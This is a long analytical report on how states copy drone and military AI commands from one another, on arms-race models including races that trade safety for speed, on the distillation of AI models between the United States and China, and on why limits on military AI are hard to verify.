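The two branches differ in how they control their units. Militarnyi's *Russia Establishes Unmanned Systems Forces* (2026), drawing on an analysis by the Polish reserve colonel Ireneusz Kulesza, lists eight Russian brigades whose place in the hierarchy is known. Five come under military districts and one under the airborne forces, and all six are matched to the groupings fighting in Ukraine. The other two form a reserve for the supreme commander. The Russian branch also places drone battalions inside artillery and engineering brigades. Russia thus seems to have given most of its drone brigades to regional commanders, which is what critics of the Ukrainian arrangement want. It copied the principle of a separate branch, and perhaps Ukraine's training and supply tasks, but not the way Ukraine commands its drone grouping.

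All the published figures on the Russian branch's size come from Ukraine. In January 2026 Oleksandr Syrskyi, then commander-in-chief, put it at 80,000 people and said that Russia planned to have 165,500 by the end of the year and nearly 210,000 by 2030 (*More than 33,000 occupiers were neutralised by Armed Forces’ USF units* (2026)). In April he put it at 101,000 (Terajima, *Russia plans to increase its Unmanned Systems Forces to 165,500* (2026)). Brovdi counted 86,000 at the start of the year and 114,000 by 1 May, an increase of 7,000 a month. Russia then had to add about 6,400 a month to reach its end-of-year target, so the plan was realistic if recruitment continued at that pace.

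By these numbers, Russia's branch would be several times the size of Ukraine's. If Ukraine's armed forces have 800,000 to 900,000 people, 2.5 per cent is about 20,000 to 22,500. However, Brovdi's figures for Russia cover drone crews and units in general, while his own force excludes the crews in Ukraine's ordinary brigades.

#### What Russia gained

Russia's drone branch was still incomplete in August 2026, nine months after Ishtuganov announced that it existed. Russia published no decree founding the branch, and the defence ministry never confirmed reports that its first head was Yuri Vaganov, a businessman without military education who had become a major supplier of drones. Some soldiers and bloggers accused him of building the branch around his own commercial interests. That August, Putin gave the post to General Denis Lyamin, a career officer, and told him to finish forming the branch,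 according to The Straits Times' *Putin names head of new Russian drone forces in military reshuffle*.

The branch could still bring practical benefits. In The Insider's *Russian UAV operators less likely to be reassigned to assault units* (2025), the drone manufacturer Sergey Tovkach explains that Russian operators were attaching modified mines and homemade charges to their drones. Industry could not mass-produce proper warheads for them because no official branch existed to order them. The analyst Ian Matveev expected commanders to send fewer experienced operators to die in infantry assaults, but feared that infantry units would lose their own drones and have to ask another branch for help, in an army known for poor coordination between branches.

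It is hard to tell which effect has been stronger. Stepanenko predicted that centralisation could make Russian drones less effective and slow innovation. The Kyiv Independent describes Rubikon's teams as elite units that hunt Ukrainian drone operators and attack supply routes, but says their quality has reportedly fallen as the organisation has grown. Rubikon is more than a year older than the official branch, so its success is better evidence for central training and testing than for the new headquarters.

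Belarus, Russia's closest ally, was also creating a drone corps in 2025, according to the Polish Institute of International Affairs' *Russia and Belarus Creating Drone Corps*. The timing is consistent with Belarus following Russia's lead, but there is too little public information to rule out other motives.

### The American senators and their two examples

The United States is the only case in which officials named foreign drone forces as an influence on a proposed command. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, congressional officials said at a briefing on 11 June 2026 that the drone branches Ukraine created in 2024 and Russia created in 2025 had partly inspired the Senate committee's proposal. Defense One's report of a committee staff member's remarks that day mentions only Ukraine.

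Ukraine is a partner of the United States and Russia a rival, so the citation alone does not show a motive. The timing makes Ukraine the more likely model. By June 2026 its drone grouping had a year of published results, while Russia's branch was seven months old and unfinished. Russia's example could show senators that an opponent considered such a force worthwhile, but it offered little evidence of whether the force worked.

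In the memo creating the office that now prepares AUTOWARCOM, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that adversaries "collectively produce millions of unmanned systems each year" (Hindustan Times, *Pete Hegseth creates new 'drone czar' role to manage Pentagon's unmanned systems*). This concern is about how much rivals produce, not how they organise their drone units. In his September speech announcing the command, he attributed the spread of cheap precision weapons to computing and commercial manufacturing (The Korea Times, *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*, 2026).

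The American design also differs from the earlier ones, since Ukraine and Russia both created a branch of the armed forces, whereas the Senate committee chose a combatant command. The case best supports the idea that states learn from other countries' wars, with fear of rival production as a further reason to act. Ryan (2026), in *Project Agincourt and the New US Autonomous Warfare Command*, lists giving allies a model as one of the American command's opportunities. He notes that Ukraine has offered one for some time, but that many Western militaries were too arrogant to learn from it. If allies now copy the American version, American prestige will have influenced them more than Ukraine's combat experience.

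### South Korea's Drone Operations Command

South Korea founded its drone command in September 2023, nine months before Ukraine's branch opened, so it cannot have copied Ukraine. North Korean drones had entered the airspace over the Seoul area in 2022, and the government wanted one body to manage drones and plan their use across the services (The Korea Herald's *Drone command faces disbandment*). The command had its own units and concentrated on strikes, while the services mostly used drones for reconnaissance. Like the British merger of 1918, the command was a response to a visible attack. Fear of a rival clearly motivated South Korea, but it did not copy North Korea's organisation.

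In January 2026 an advisory panel of South Korea's defence ministry recommended closing the Drone Operations Command because its work overlapped with that of the services. The panel proposed replacing it with a centre that would handle long-term tasks but not operate drones. The Dong-Ilbo's *South Korea to disband Drone Operations Command* (2026) reports worries that closing the command would slow the development of drone capabilities and doctrine.

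The closure also had a political background. Investigators allege that in October 2024 the command flew drones over Pyongyang to provoke North Korea and give President Yoon Suk Yeol a pretext for martial law, which he declared that December. The government had created the panel to examine military units linked to the declaration. The panel gave duplication as the reason for the closure, but without the scandal South Korea might have reformed the command instead. The case is therefore weaker evidence against central drone commands than it first appears.

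The Defense Drone Agency replaced the command on 1 November 2026. It has 100 staff, compared with about 280 at the old headquarters, and commands no combat units. In terms of the four powers, South Korea returned operational use to the services and kept some central influence over testing and standards:

- The agency reviews overlapping requests from the services, tests equipment and works to standardise it.
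- The Joint Chiefs of Staff make the final decision on what the forces need.
- The existing procurement administration still signs the contracts.

The Korea Times' *Korea swaps drone command for smaller agency focused on development, procurement* (2026) reports that the share of officers ranked major or above will rise from 17 per cent to more than half. Their number will go from about 48 to more than 50, so the cuts fall almost entirely on junior posts. The agency keeps the old commander and the rank of major general for its head. South Korea thus removed the command's forces but kept its senior posts, which partly supports the critics who doubt that a military can close a headquarters.

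Korean officials justified the change by pointing to the war in Ukraine. They told reporters in June 2026 that dedicated units had operated drones there at first, but that divisions, brigades and battalions had gradually taken them over (The Korea Times' *Korea launches joint drone headquarters* (2026)). Two weeks earlier, American congressional officials had cited the same war in support of a central command. Ukraine has both a central drone force and crews in its ordinary brigades, so each government could find its preferred structure there.

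South Korea does plan to model its drone purchasing system on one American programme, the Pentagon's Blue UAS, which approves commercial drones for military use. Officials hope this will speed up the purchase of more than 20,000 cheap drones. An anonymous military official said in January that drone purchases had effectively stalled after the panel's recommendation, according to The Korea Herald's *Army’s new drone unit raises efficiency concerns*. This suggests that abolishing a central buyer or planner can also cause delays.

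### Military AI offices after the American centre

The United States founded its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center in June 2018. Seven other countries have since set up a body with at least part of its role. China had founded two research centres a few months before the American one. The table shows each body at or soon after its founding.

| Country | Body | Founded | Place in the hierarchy | Staff or budget | Stated purpose |
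|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Research centres for AI and for unmanned systems | Early 2018 | Academy of Military Sciences | More than 200 researchers by early 2019 | Research for "intelligentised" warfare |
| India | Defence AI Council and Defence AI Project Agency | 2019 | Council under the defence minister, agency under the department for defence production | 1 billion rupees a year for projects | Guide and fund the adoption of AI |
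| Britain | Defence AI Centre | 2022 | Strategic Command | – | Make the armed forces "AI ready" |
| Russia | Department for AI development | By August 2022 | Defence ministry | – | Speed up the use of AI in weapons |
| Singapore | Digital and Intelligence Service | October 2022 | Equal to the army, navy and air force | – | Counter digital threats and combine military intelligence |
| South Korea | Defense AI Center | April 2024 | Agency for Defense Development | About 110 people | Apply AI as the number of recruits falls |
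| France | Ministerial Agency for AI in Defence | May 2024 | Directly under the defence minister | About €300 million a year | Keep control of defence AI in French hands |
| Israel | AI and Autonomy Administration | January 2025 | Defence ministry's research directorate | – | Combine development for all the services |

The earliest dates are evidence that countries did not simply copy the American centre. In February 2018, four months before that centre existed, India appointed the task force that led to its council. Britain announced an AI laboratory at its defence research agency in May 2018, though its central office came later. Governments could see the rapid progress in machine learning, and several drew similar conclusions at about the same time.

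Contact between allies plausibly influenced many of the later offices. In September 2020 the American centre started the AI Partnership for Defense, a forum in which officials from friendly countries discuss how to adopt military AI. Britain, France, Israel and South Korea attended from the beginning, and Singapore joined in 2021. All five founded the bodies in the table after joining. But France already had a small coordination cell for defence AI in 2019, and the forum's members, as wealthy countries with strong technology sectors, might have created such offices anyway.

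The designs suggest that countries copied at most the principle of a central body. The British and South Korean offices have almost the same name as the American one, but the structures vary. South Korea put its centre inside a weapons research agency, France gave its agency direct access to the minister, and Singapore created an entire service whose work goes far beyond AI. France, South Korea and Israel founded their bodies after the Pentagon had already absorbed the original centre into a larger office, so they can hardly have been copying its exact form as a proven success.

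There is little sign that fear of the American centre drove any of these decisions. China acted before the centre opened, and Russia created its department four years after the opening, during a war that gave it more urgent reasons to seek better weapons. Fear of falling behind in the technology may still have mattered, but that fear would lead a government to buy computers and hire engineers whether or not its rival had an AI office.

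### China since 2024

China has announced no counterpart to AUTOWARCOM or to Ukraine's drone branch. Its Information Support Force, founded in 2024, runs the networks that military AI needs to move data from sensors to commanders. The force therefore probably plays an important part in military AI, but that does not make it responsible for AI in general or for drones. The research centres of 2018 belong to a different organisation.

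Chinese documents are clearer about the leadership's aims than about who is in charge. The Communist Party's congress report of October 2022 called for faster development of unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities. In October 2025 the party's recommendations for the next five-year plan repeated this aim and added defences against such systems. A month earlier, China had displayed unmanned land, sea and air vehicles at a military parade in Beijing. The documents set a goal for the armed forces as a whole, and the parade did not reveal who buys the equipment or writes its software.

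China's military services most likely keep their own drones, while bodies under the Central Military Commission set priorities and direct research. This is an inference from the general structure of the Chinese armed forces. They publish neither a budget for military AI nor a full account of how they organise it, so a central office could exist without outsiders knowing.

The lack of a Chinese response to AUTOWARCOM is weak evidence, since Hegseth announced the command only two months ago. China's response to Ukraine's drone branch is more informative. Chinese officers have had more than two years to study the branch, and China has the factories to equip a similar force, yet it has announced none. A state can be interested in drones, and see a drone force fight in a major war, without creating a command for them.

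## How copying changes an arms race

A copied command affects an arms race only if it changes what the two sides buy, what they believe about each other, or how much a lead is worth. A government can set up a headquarters without changing any of these. Mathematical models help distinguish these effects, although none can predict what a particular government will do.

### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker, began to write the causes of war as equations while serving in an ambulance unit in the First World War. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, gives the result as

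$$\frac{dx}{dt} = ky - ax + g, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = lx - by + h$$

Here *x* and *y* are the two countries' levels of arms. The reaction coefficients *k* and *l* measure how strongly each country responds to the other's arms. The cost coefficients *a* and *b* measure how much each country's own arms burden slows its build-up. The grievances *g* and *h* make each country arm even against an unarmed rival.

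If both countries have the same coefficients, they stop arming when *ky* + *g* = *ax* with *x* = *y*, which gives

$$x^* = \frac{g}{a-k}$$

With a cost coefficient of 0.6 and a grievance of 1, the outcome depends heavily on the reaction coefficient:

| Reaction coefficient | Level at which arms settle |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 10 |
| 0.55 | 20 |
| 0.59 | 100 |
| 0.6 | None, arms grow at a steady rate |
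| Above 0.6 | None, arms grow faster and faster |

Raising the coefficient by a tenth, from 0.5 to 0.55, doubles the arms on both sides. The same change has a much smaller effect when the countries react weakly to each other.

A copied command that only regroups existing offices changes no coefficient, so it doesn't affect the race. If the command's staff respond to every report of a rival's purchase by placing an order of their own, the reaction coefficient rises. If the command becomes the "sales team" for drones that Justin Logan expects, it weakens resistance to spending, which lowers the cost coefficient. A drop from 0.6 to 0.55 also doubles the level at which arms settle, from 10 to 20. But the command could instead steady the race. Specialists who can tell a working weapon from a parade model might persuade their government to ignore some of what the rival buys. If that lowered both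 reaction coefficients from 0.5 to 0.4, arms would settle at 5 instead of 10.

A third country that copies two stable rivals can destabilise their arms race. If each country has a cost coefficient of 0.6 and reacts to every rival with a coefficient of 0.35, the arms levels of two countries settle at 4. With three countries they never settle, because each country reacts to two rivals with a combined strength of 0.7, which is more than the cost coefficient.

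Slow reactions can also make a race unstable. Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, study a version in which governments respond to arms levels as they stood some time ago. The delay covers intelligence work, parliamentary debate and factory building. For two identical countries, their condition for stability reduces to *k* < *a* together with

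$$\tau < \frac{\pi}{2(a+k)}$$

where τ is the delay. With coefficients of 0.6 and 0.5, the limit is about 1.43 time units. Beyond it, the countries overtake each other in turn, by a larger margin each time. In this model a command that speeds up procurement steadies the race, as long as it does not also make the government react more strongly. The result depends on the assumption that governments are equally slow to notice their own costs.

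#### Where the model fails

Richardson tested his equations on the military spending of the two European alliances from 1908 to 1914, which grew exponentially, as it would in an unstable race. But a military-industrial lobby in each country could produce the same growth, as could both sides responding to a third party. Smith reports that most surveys of later research find limited evidence for stable equations of this kind. India and Pakistan fitted the pattern fairly well from 1962 to 1997, but they seem to have stopped fitting it at about the time both became nuclear powers.

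Even a good fit would be hard to interpret, because the cost coefficient could stand for economic exhaustion, bureaucratic inertia or the speed at which a country approaches a planned level of arms. Some scholars reject the idea of action and reaction and explain weapons programmes by domestic politics. Richardson called his equations a description of what people would do "if they did not stop to think". The equations are much more useful for showing which quantities a copied command would have to change than for forecasting the size of the change.

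### What a rival learns from a new command

In Richardson's model, countries respond to each other's actual arms, whereas real governments respond to estimates. If both sides overestimate by the same proportion, the error can be enough to remove the equilibrium. For example, if each country reacts with a coefficient of 0.5 but overestimates the other's arms by 20 per cent, it behaves as if the coefficient were 0.6, and arms grow without limit.

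Bayes' rule shows how the sight of a new command should change an estimate. Suppose an observer gives a rival a 30 per cent chance of a real lead in military AI. Countries with a lead found a command 90 per cent of the time, and other countries 60 per cent of the time. When the rival founds one, the chance that it leads becomes

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.9}{0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.6} \approx 0.39$$

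The estimate rises from 30 to 39 per cent, because most countries without a lead would have founded a command as well. The numbers are illustrative, but they show how copying weakens the signal:

| Share of countries without a lead that found a command | Estimate after seeing a command | Estimate after seeing none |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79% | 5% |
| 60% | 39% | 10% |
| 90% | 30% | 30% |

In the last row, countries with and without a lead are equally likely to have a command, so seeing one does not change the observer's estimate of 30 per cent. The same is true if every country founds one. A new kind of command is therefore most alarming when few countries have it. An observer who has not noticed how common such commands have become will keep using the top row and overreact.

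Double counting causes a similar error. The decision to found a command also leads to a budget request and speeches by its commander. An observer who treats the founding, the budget request and a speech as three independent, equally strong signs raises the estimate to 59 per cent instead of 39.

A small change in belief can still trigger a large response. Suppose a weapons programme costs a country 1 unit, and being unprepared for a rival with a real lead would do 3 units of damage. The country should start the programme once it thinks a lead is more than 33 per cent likely. A rise in its estimate from 30 to 39 per cent would therefore take it from waiting to paying for the whole programme. If the country had begun at 10 per cent, its estimate would have risen only to 14 per cent and it would have done nothing.

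#### The missile gap

In the late 1950s, the United States feared a Soviet missile lead that did not exist. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, many American politicians and officials expected a "missile gap", with far more intercontinental missiles on the Soviet side. Official estimates allowed for several hundred Soviet missiles within a few years. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories turned out missiles like sausages, and John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. In September 1961, after a year of photographs from spy satellites, an American intelligence estimate put the number of Soviet launchers at 10 to 25, fewer than the United States had.

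Sputnik was good evidence that Soviet engineers could build a powerful rocket, but it gave little indication of how many they had built. Khrushchev's boasts were even weaker evidence of the number, because a leader with few missiles had at least as much reason to boast as one with many. American analysts also had little information that could have lowered their estimates until satellites photographed the places where they expected to find missiles.

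The United States expanded its missile programmes and eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Fear of the missile gap cannot explain all of them, because Kennedy's officials settled on that number after they knew the gap was false. Air Force demands and domestic politics also mattered. The Soviet Union then built up its own force and caught up in numbers by about 1970. The race continued after the original mistake was corrected because by then each side had real missiles to respond to.

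### Races in which speed costs safety

Richardson's model leaves out a danger central to work on AI races, that competitors may neglect safety to finish first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, there is a 30 per cent chance of disaster.

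The teams' choices also depend on their enmity, *e*. At *e* = 0, a team does not mind if another wins safely. At *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. From the formulas in the paper, the chance of disaster with two teams is:

| Enmity and maximum capability | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| *e* = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
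| *e* = 0.5, µ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| *e* = 0.5, µ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Knowing a rival's progress can thus raise the danger. When capabilities are public, the leading team sees how close the next one is and gives up just enough safety to stay ahead. Its safety level is

$$s = \min\left(\frac{\Delta}{e},\, 1\right)$$

where Δ is its lead. At *e* = 1, a lead of 0.5 means a 50 per cent chance of disaster, and if the second team copies enough to halve the lead, the chance rises to 75 per cent. Copying can also bring in new competitors. In the case in the top row of the table, five teams with public capabilities face a 67 per cent chance of disaster, compared with 42 per cent for two.

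The bottom row is an exception, because public knowledge is safer there than private knowledge. When capability counts for little and enmity is moderate, a team that does not know its rival's position takes large risks in case the rival is close.

These teams choose their safety level once and cannot respond to each other afterwards. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion about information by letting two firms adjust their speed continuously. In their model, safety research advances at a fixed rate, and whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of it, there is a risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. If the risk is low, the firms always race. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the leader pauses at times so that safety can catch up. At intermediate levels of risk, either pattern can be an equilibrium.

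For two firms that start level with the safety threshold, racing for ever pays better than advancing with safety if

$$\lambda < (1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$$

Here λ is the effective hazard, the model's term for a kind of average risk, *g* is the speed of safety research as a share of the maximum development speed, and α − β is the growth in each firm's profits when both advance together at full speed. If safety research moves at 60 per cent of full speed and profits grow by 10 per cent a year, the firms would accept any disaster risk below about 4 per cent a year in order to race.

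Secrecy makes restraint harder in this model. If a firm can hide its progress for some time, it can build a larger lead before its rival notices and speeds up, so it has more reason to break the restraint. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. Their model is probably the better guide where governments can watch each other for years and respond, while the earlier one fits a short final sprint that leaves no time to respond.

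### Imitating whatever pays

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, make copying itself the driving force. Their players do not calculate the best strategy. They look at another player and tend to adopt its strategy if it earns more. Player A copies player B with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(f_B-f_A)}}$$

where *f* is a player's payoff and β measures how much payoffs influence the choice. (This β has nothing to do with the one in the profit formula.) With β = 0.1, A copies a player who earns 10 more with a probability of 73 per cent, an equal with 50 per cent, and one who earns 10 less with 27 per cent.

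The players develop AI over many rounds. Safe players pay a cost and advance at speed 1. Unsafe players avoid the cost and move faster, but they may suffer a setback that wipes out their gains. Some players start safe and then repeat their opponent's last move. If the final prize is close and large, and unsafe players are 1.5 times as fast, the result depends on the probability of a setback for a player who is always unsafe:

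- Below 33 per cent, unsafe development spreads, and it is also better for the players as a group.
- Between 33 and 78 per cent, unsafe development still spreads, although everyone would be better off if all played safe.
- Above 78 per cent, safe development spreads, because unsafe players fail too often to be worth copying.

The middle range grows with more competitors, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who cuts corners and wins. If the prize is far off, the profits from each round matter more than the final victory, and safe strategies usually dominate. Monitoring then becomes more important than speed. In some of these distant races, players are more cautious than is good for them.

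The imitation rule assumes that players can see who is doing well. A government deciding whether to copy AUTOWARCOM has no results to judge it by, which puts the government close to β = 0, where players copy failures as readily as successes.

#### Tests and objections

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people played a similar game, in which an unsafe choice moved a player 1.5 steps instead of 1. The maximum risk of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 per cent. Contrary to the hypotheses registered in advance, people played no more safely at 90 per cent than at 60, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices.

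Further analysis of 338 participants showed that they responded to each other instead. In a full version of the statistical model, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.9 times as high after the opponent had made one. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks. These findings fit the idea that a rival's visible move can matter more than the danger, but they are exploratory and a new experiment is needed to confirm them. The players were also individuals in a game, who did not answer to voters or generals.

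Language models behave differently again. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) compares them with the evolutionary model, which at its main setting predicts unsafe play of 99, 98 and 2 per cent as the risk rises from low to high. In the paper's small trial, a Qwen model always played safe at all three risk levels when the game was about technology. Under other stories with the same rules, its unsafe play ranged from 0 to about 33 per cent. A military that used language models to simulate an arms race could therefore get a result that depends on how its staff described the race.

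Other critics question how much the winner would gain. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) objects that most models assume the winner takes everything and neglect the social setting, including chances for laboratories to cooperate on safety tests. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that a decisive lead is less likely than supporters of racing often assume, partly because rivals can attack a leader's programme or threaten to. If so, racing is no longer the best response to everything the other side might do. A smaller gain from winning would weaken the competitive pressure in all of these models, including the pressure to copy.

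### Copying an AI model in months

Russia took 17 months to follow Ukraine in creating a drone branch, but AI models can spread much faster. Anyone with suitable computers can run a model on the day its developer releases the weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. If the developer keeps the weights secret, a competitor can still send the model many questions and train another model on its answers. This method, called distillation, reproduces some of the original's abilities at much lower cost.

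In February 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each reported attempts to distil their models. According to Lawfare, Anthropic said Chinese laboratories had used 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct 16 million exchanges with Claude. In April the White House accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of distilling models on an "industrial scale". Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) also reports that Michael Kratsios, a White House official, argued that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up over time.

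The NSA, the FBI and the American cybersecurity agency CISA made the most formal accusation in a joint advisory on 8 September. They alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens, or fragments of text, since late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness" (ITPro's *What is AI distillation?*). CyberScoop reports that the agencies also called distillation a critical part of China's industrial policy for AI.

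China rejected the charge the next day. Its commerce ministry called distillation a neutral, common technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese firms. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, adds that the advisory provided no evidence. The ministry also claimed that the United States had "extensively distilled Chinese models", according to ITPro. *US-China AI race heats up over alleged model ‘distillation’*, in National Herald, reports that a foreign ministry spokesperson credited China's progress to self-reliance, and describes the advisory as more technically detailed than earlier accusations.

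The two governments' positions are partly compatible, because distillation is a normal technique, but a firm that uses it through fraudulent accounts still breaks the provider's terms. It is harder to say how much of China's progress depends on distillation.

#### How large the gap is

The research group Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites this figure and adds about two months because American firms often keep their best models internal for longer before release. It also cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that the leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. That should produce a lead of 13 months, of which distillation recovers about 6.5. Evidence about how well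 distillation works is scarce, so the exact figure deserves little confidence.

Test scores are less consistent. In October, The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reported a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the best Chinese models were 3 per cent behind American ones, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year. The estimate relied on the LiveBench benchmark, where DeepSeek scored 81.1 and Anthropic 83.4. By late November, the best Chinese model scored 47 on another index and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The tests differ, new American models had appeared in between, and the second index had recently changed its method. Tom's Hardware expects restrictions on chips and distillation to widen the gap to as much as nine months.

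These figures make a current Chinese lead in general models unlikely, though they don't measure military AI, which also needs suitable weapons, secret data and trained users. Qian observes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that many people in Washington fear a Chinese lead anyway. They point to China's electricity supply, its engineers or its government plans, mistaking resources and ambitions for capability. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but a shortage of advanced chips limits how much of it China can use for AI. This fear resembles the earlier one about a missile gap, although today's observers have far better measurements to check it against.

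### The motive to race and the motive to hide

Quick copying reduces what a leader can gain from a breakthrough. Suppose a lead is worth 1 unit a month until the rival catches up, and racing for it costs 10 units. If the rival needs 13 months to catch up, the leader gains 3 units by racing. If distillation cuts the lead to 6.5 months, the leader loses 3.5 units and would do better not to race.

The leader can also try to prevent copying. If secrecy lowers the leader's payoff by 2 but restores the full 13-month lead, racing in secret has a net payoff of 1. Secrecy would no longer be worthwhile if it lowered the payoff by more than 3. Quick copying therefore discourages racing when secrecy is difficult, but otherwise encourages the leader to hide its work. It has little effect on a government that expects a short lead to win a war outright, because that government will value the first month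 far more than the thirteenth.

Anthropic and OpenAI now conceal their models' full reasoning from users and look for suspicious accounts. ChinaTalk reports that, according to Anthropic, early evidence suggests these measures have cut the data lost to distillation by 90 to 99 per cent. But a firm that sells a coding model has to show customers the code the model writes, and competitors can learn from that code. The firm could hide the model completely only by giving up the revenue from selling it.

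Copying also ties the follower's speed to the leader's, because a follower that learns from each new release slows down when releases stop. ChinaTalk argues that if American laboratories held back new models for six extra months, Chinese laboratories would lose roughly six months of material to learn from, and the gap might barely change. If so, the United States would lose less of its lead in a slowdown than many people fear. A follower could still get ahead by spending the money it saves through copying on its own inventions, so the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, overstated the point when he said that Chinese firms "can never get ahead" because they distil American models.

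That argument concerns delaying releases while the American firms continue to develop better models in private. The delay would protect their lead, but it would also create the hidden progress that makes restraint harder in Fudenberg and Koh's model. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that secrecy makes it harder for the public to debate the dangers.

Armed forces can hide a model more easily than a company can, because they do not have to give customers access to it. A rival cannot distil or benchmark a targeting model that runs only on closed military networks unless it steals the model or captures a weapon that contains it. Otherwise, it has to judge the model by outside signs such as budgets, exercises and the founding of a command, and copying has made these signs less informative.

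## Why limits on military AI are hard to verify

Rivals who judge each other by budgets and new headquarters could replace some of this guesswork by agreeing to limit a military use of AI and allowing inspections, much as the superpowers did with nuclear missiles. In some race models, knowing more about a rival raises the danger, but neither side has much reason to keep an agreement that nobody can check. Limits on AI are hard to check because an outsider can rarely tell a military system from a civilian one, and an inspection thorough enough to distinguish them would also expose secrets.

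### Distinguishability and integration

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) traces the difficulty of verifying arms limits to two properties of a technology. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell its military use from its civilian use. It depends on what the equipment looks like, how manufacturers develop it, where its owners deploy it and how quickly they can convert it. Integration is how widely the technology has spread through the armed forces and the economy. Inspectors need to see more when distinguishability is low, but high integration makes each inspection more harmful to the inspected state, because it can also reveal information about weapons and products outside the agreement that use the same technology.

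| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles and space rockets from about 1970: few obstacles to agreement | Warships in the 1920s and 1930s: agreement possible with little or no inspection |
| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear technology: agreement possible with intrusive inspections | Anti-satellite weapons since about 1970, cyber weapons, drones since 2006: a "dead zone" for arms control |

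The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit long-range missiles only after these became easier to tell apart from space rockets. When the two sides discussed a missile freeze in 1964, Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles shared boosters and launch sites, so the Americans asked to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the space rockets had grown larger and still took off from well-known sites, while the missiles stood in underground silos. The United States stopped asking for inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits. Better satellites also helped, but Vaynman and Volpe attribute the change mainly to the growing difference between the two kinds of rocket.

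The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 could do without inspectors because warships had heavy guns and armour that merchant ships lacked. Inspectors would also have seen much else in the shipyards. A nuclear plant can make either reactor fuel or material for a bomb, so the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 needed inspections. Governments accepted them because inspecting such a plant reveals little about the rest of a country's forces. West German officials worried in 1967 about industrial espionage, but only within the nuclear industry.

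Anti-satellite weapons were hard to distinguish from peaceful spacecraft, because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. The Soviets wanted a ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, and the Americans refused but could not find a way to prove that the shuttle was harmless. The Reagan administration also told Congress in 1984 that inspections could disclose too much about other American space systems. Three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989 failed.

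Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 weapons technologies. Of the five in the dead zone, only biotechnology has a treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no formal verification system. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, treat that convention as a warning. Many private firms and governments around the world can do biological research, and most of it is dual-use. Fujimoto and Benz expect military AI to be even harder to verify, because software is intangible and changes quickly.

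Vaynman and Volpe also put AI in the dead zone, because its purpose is hidden in code and it is spreading into almost everything armies and companies do. This placement is a forecast, since their data leave out technologies that are only components of weapons. A technology's place in the table can also change. Rockets became easier to control when governments built and deployed them differently, while drones became harder to control when cheap commercial models spread.

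### What inspectors could also learn

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states refuse to open their territory to inspectors because the inspectors may learn enough to help an attacker. They use this to explain why rivals rarely agree to limit arms, even though a deal could leave them equally strong for less money. In their view, fear of secret cheating cannot fully explain it, because a state could dispel that fear by letting inspectors in.

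In their model, one state might arm in secret and the other watches it. A deal without inspections can deter cheating only if

$$\delta\,[\lambda+\tau(1-\lambda)]\,S \;\ge\; \delta\lambda G-k$$

In each period, τ is the chance that the watching state detects a secret programme, and λ is the chance that the programme succeeds. *G* is the cheater's gain from success, and *k* is the cost of trying. *S* is the total that the deal saves both sides, which limits how much they can spend on rewarding compliance, and δ discounts the future. Inspections raise τ, and a similar condition then applies.

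Suppose, for illustration, that δ is 0.95, *S* is 5, *G* is 10 and *k* is 0.3, all invented values. If a secret programme has a 20 per cent chance of success per period, the watching state needs at least a 17 per cent chance of detecting it. If the chance of success is 40 per cent, the minimum rises to 56 per cent. This example shows why something a state can finish quickly, such as a software update, needs much closer monitoring than a new warship.

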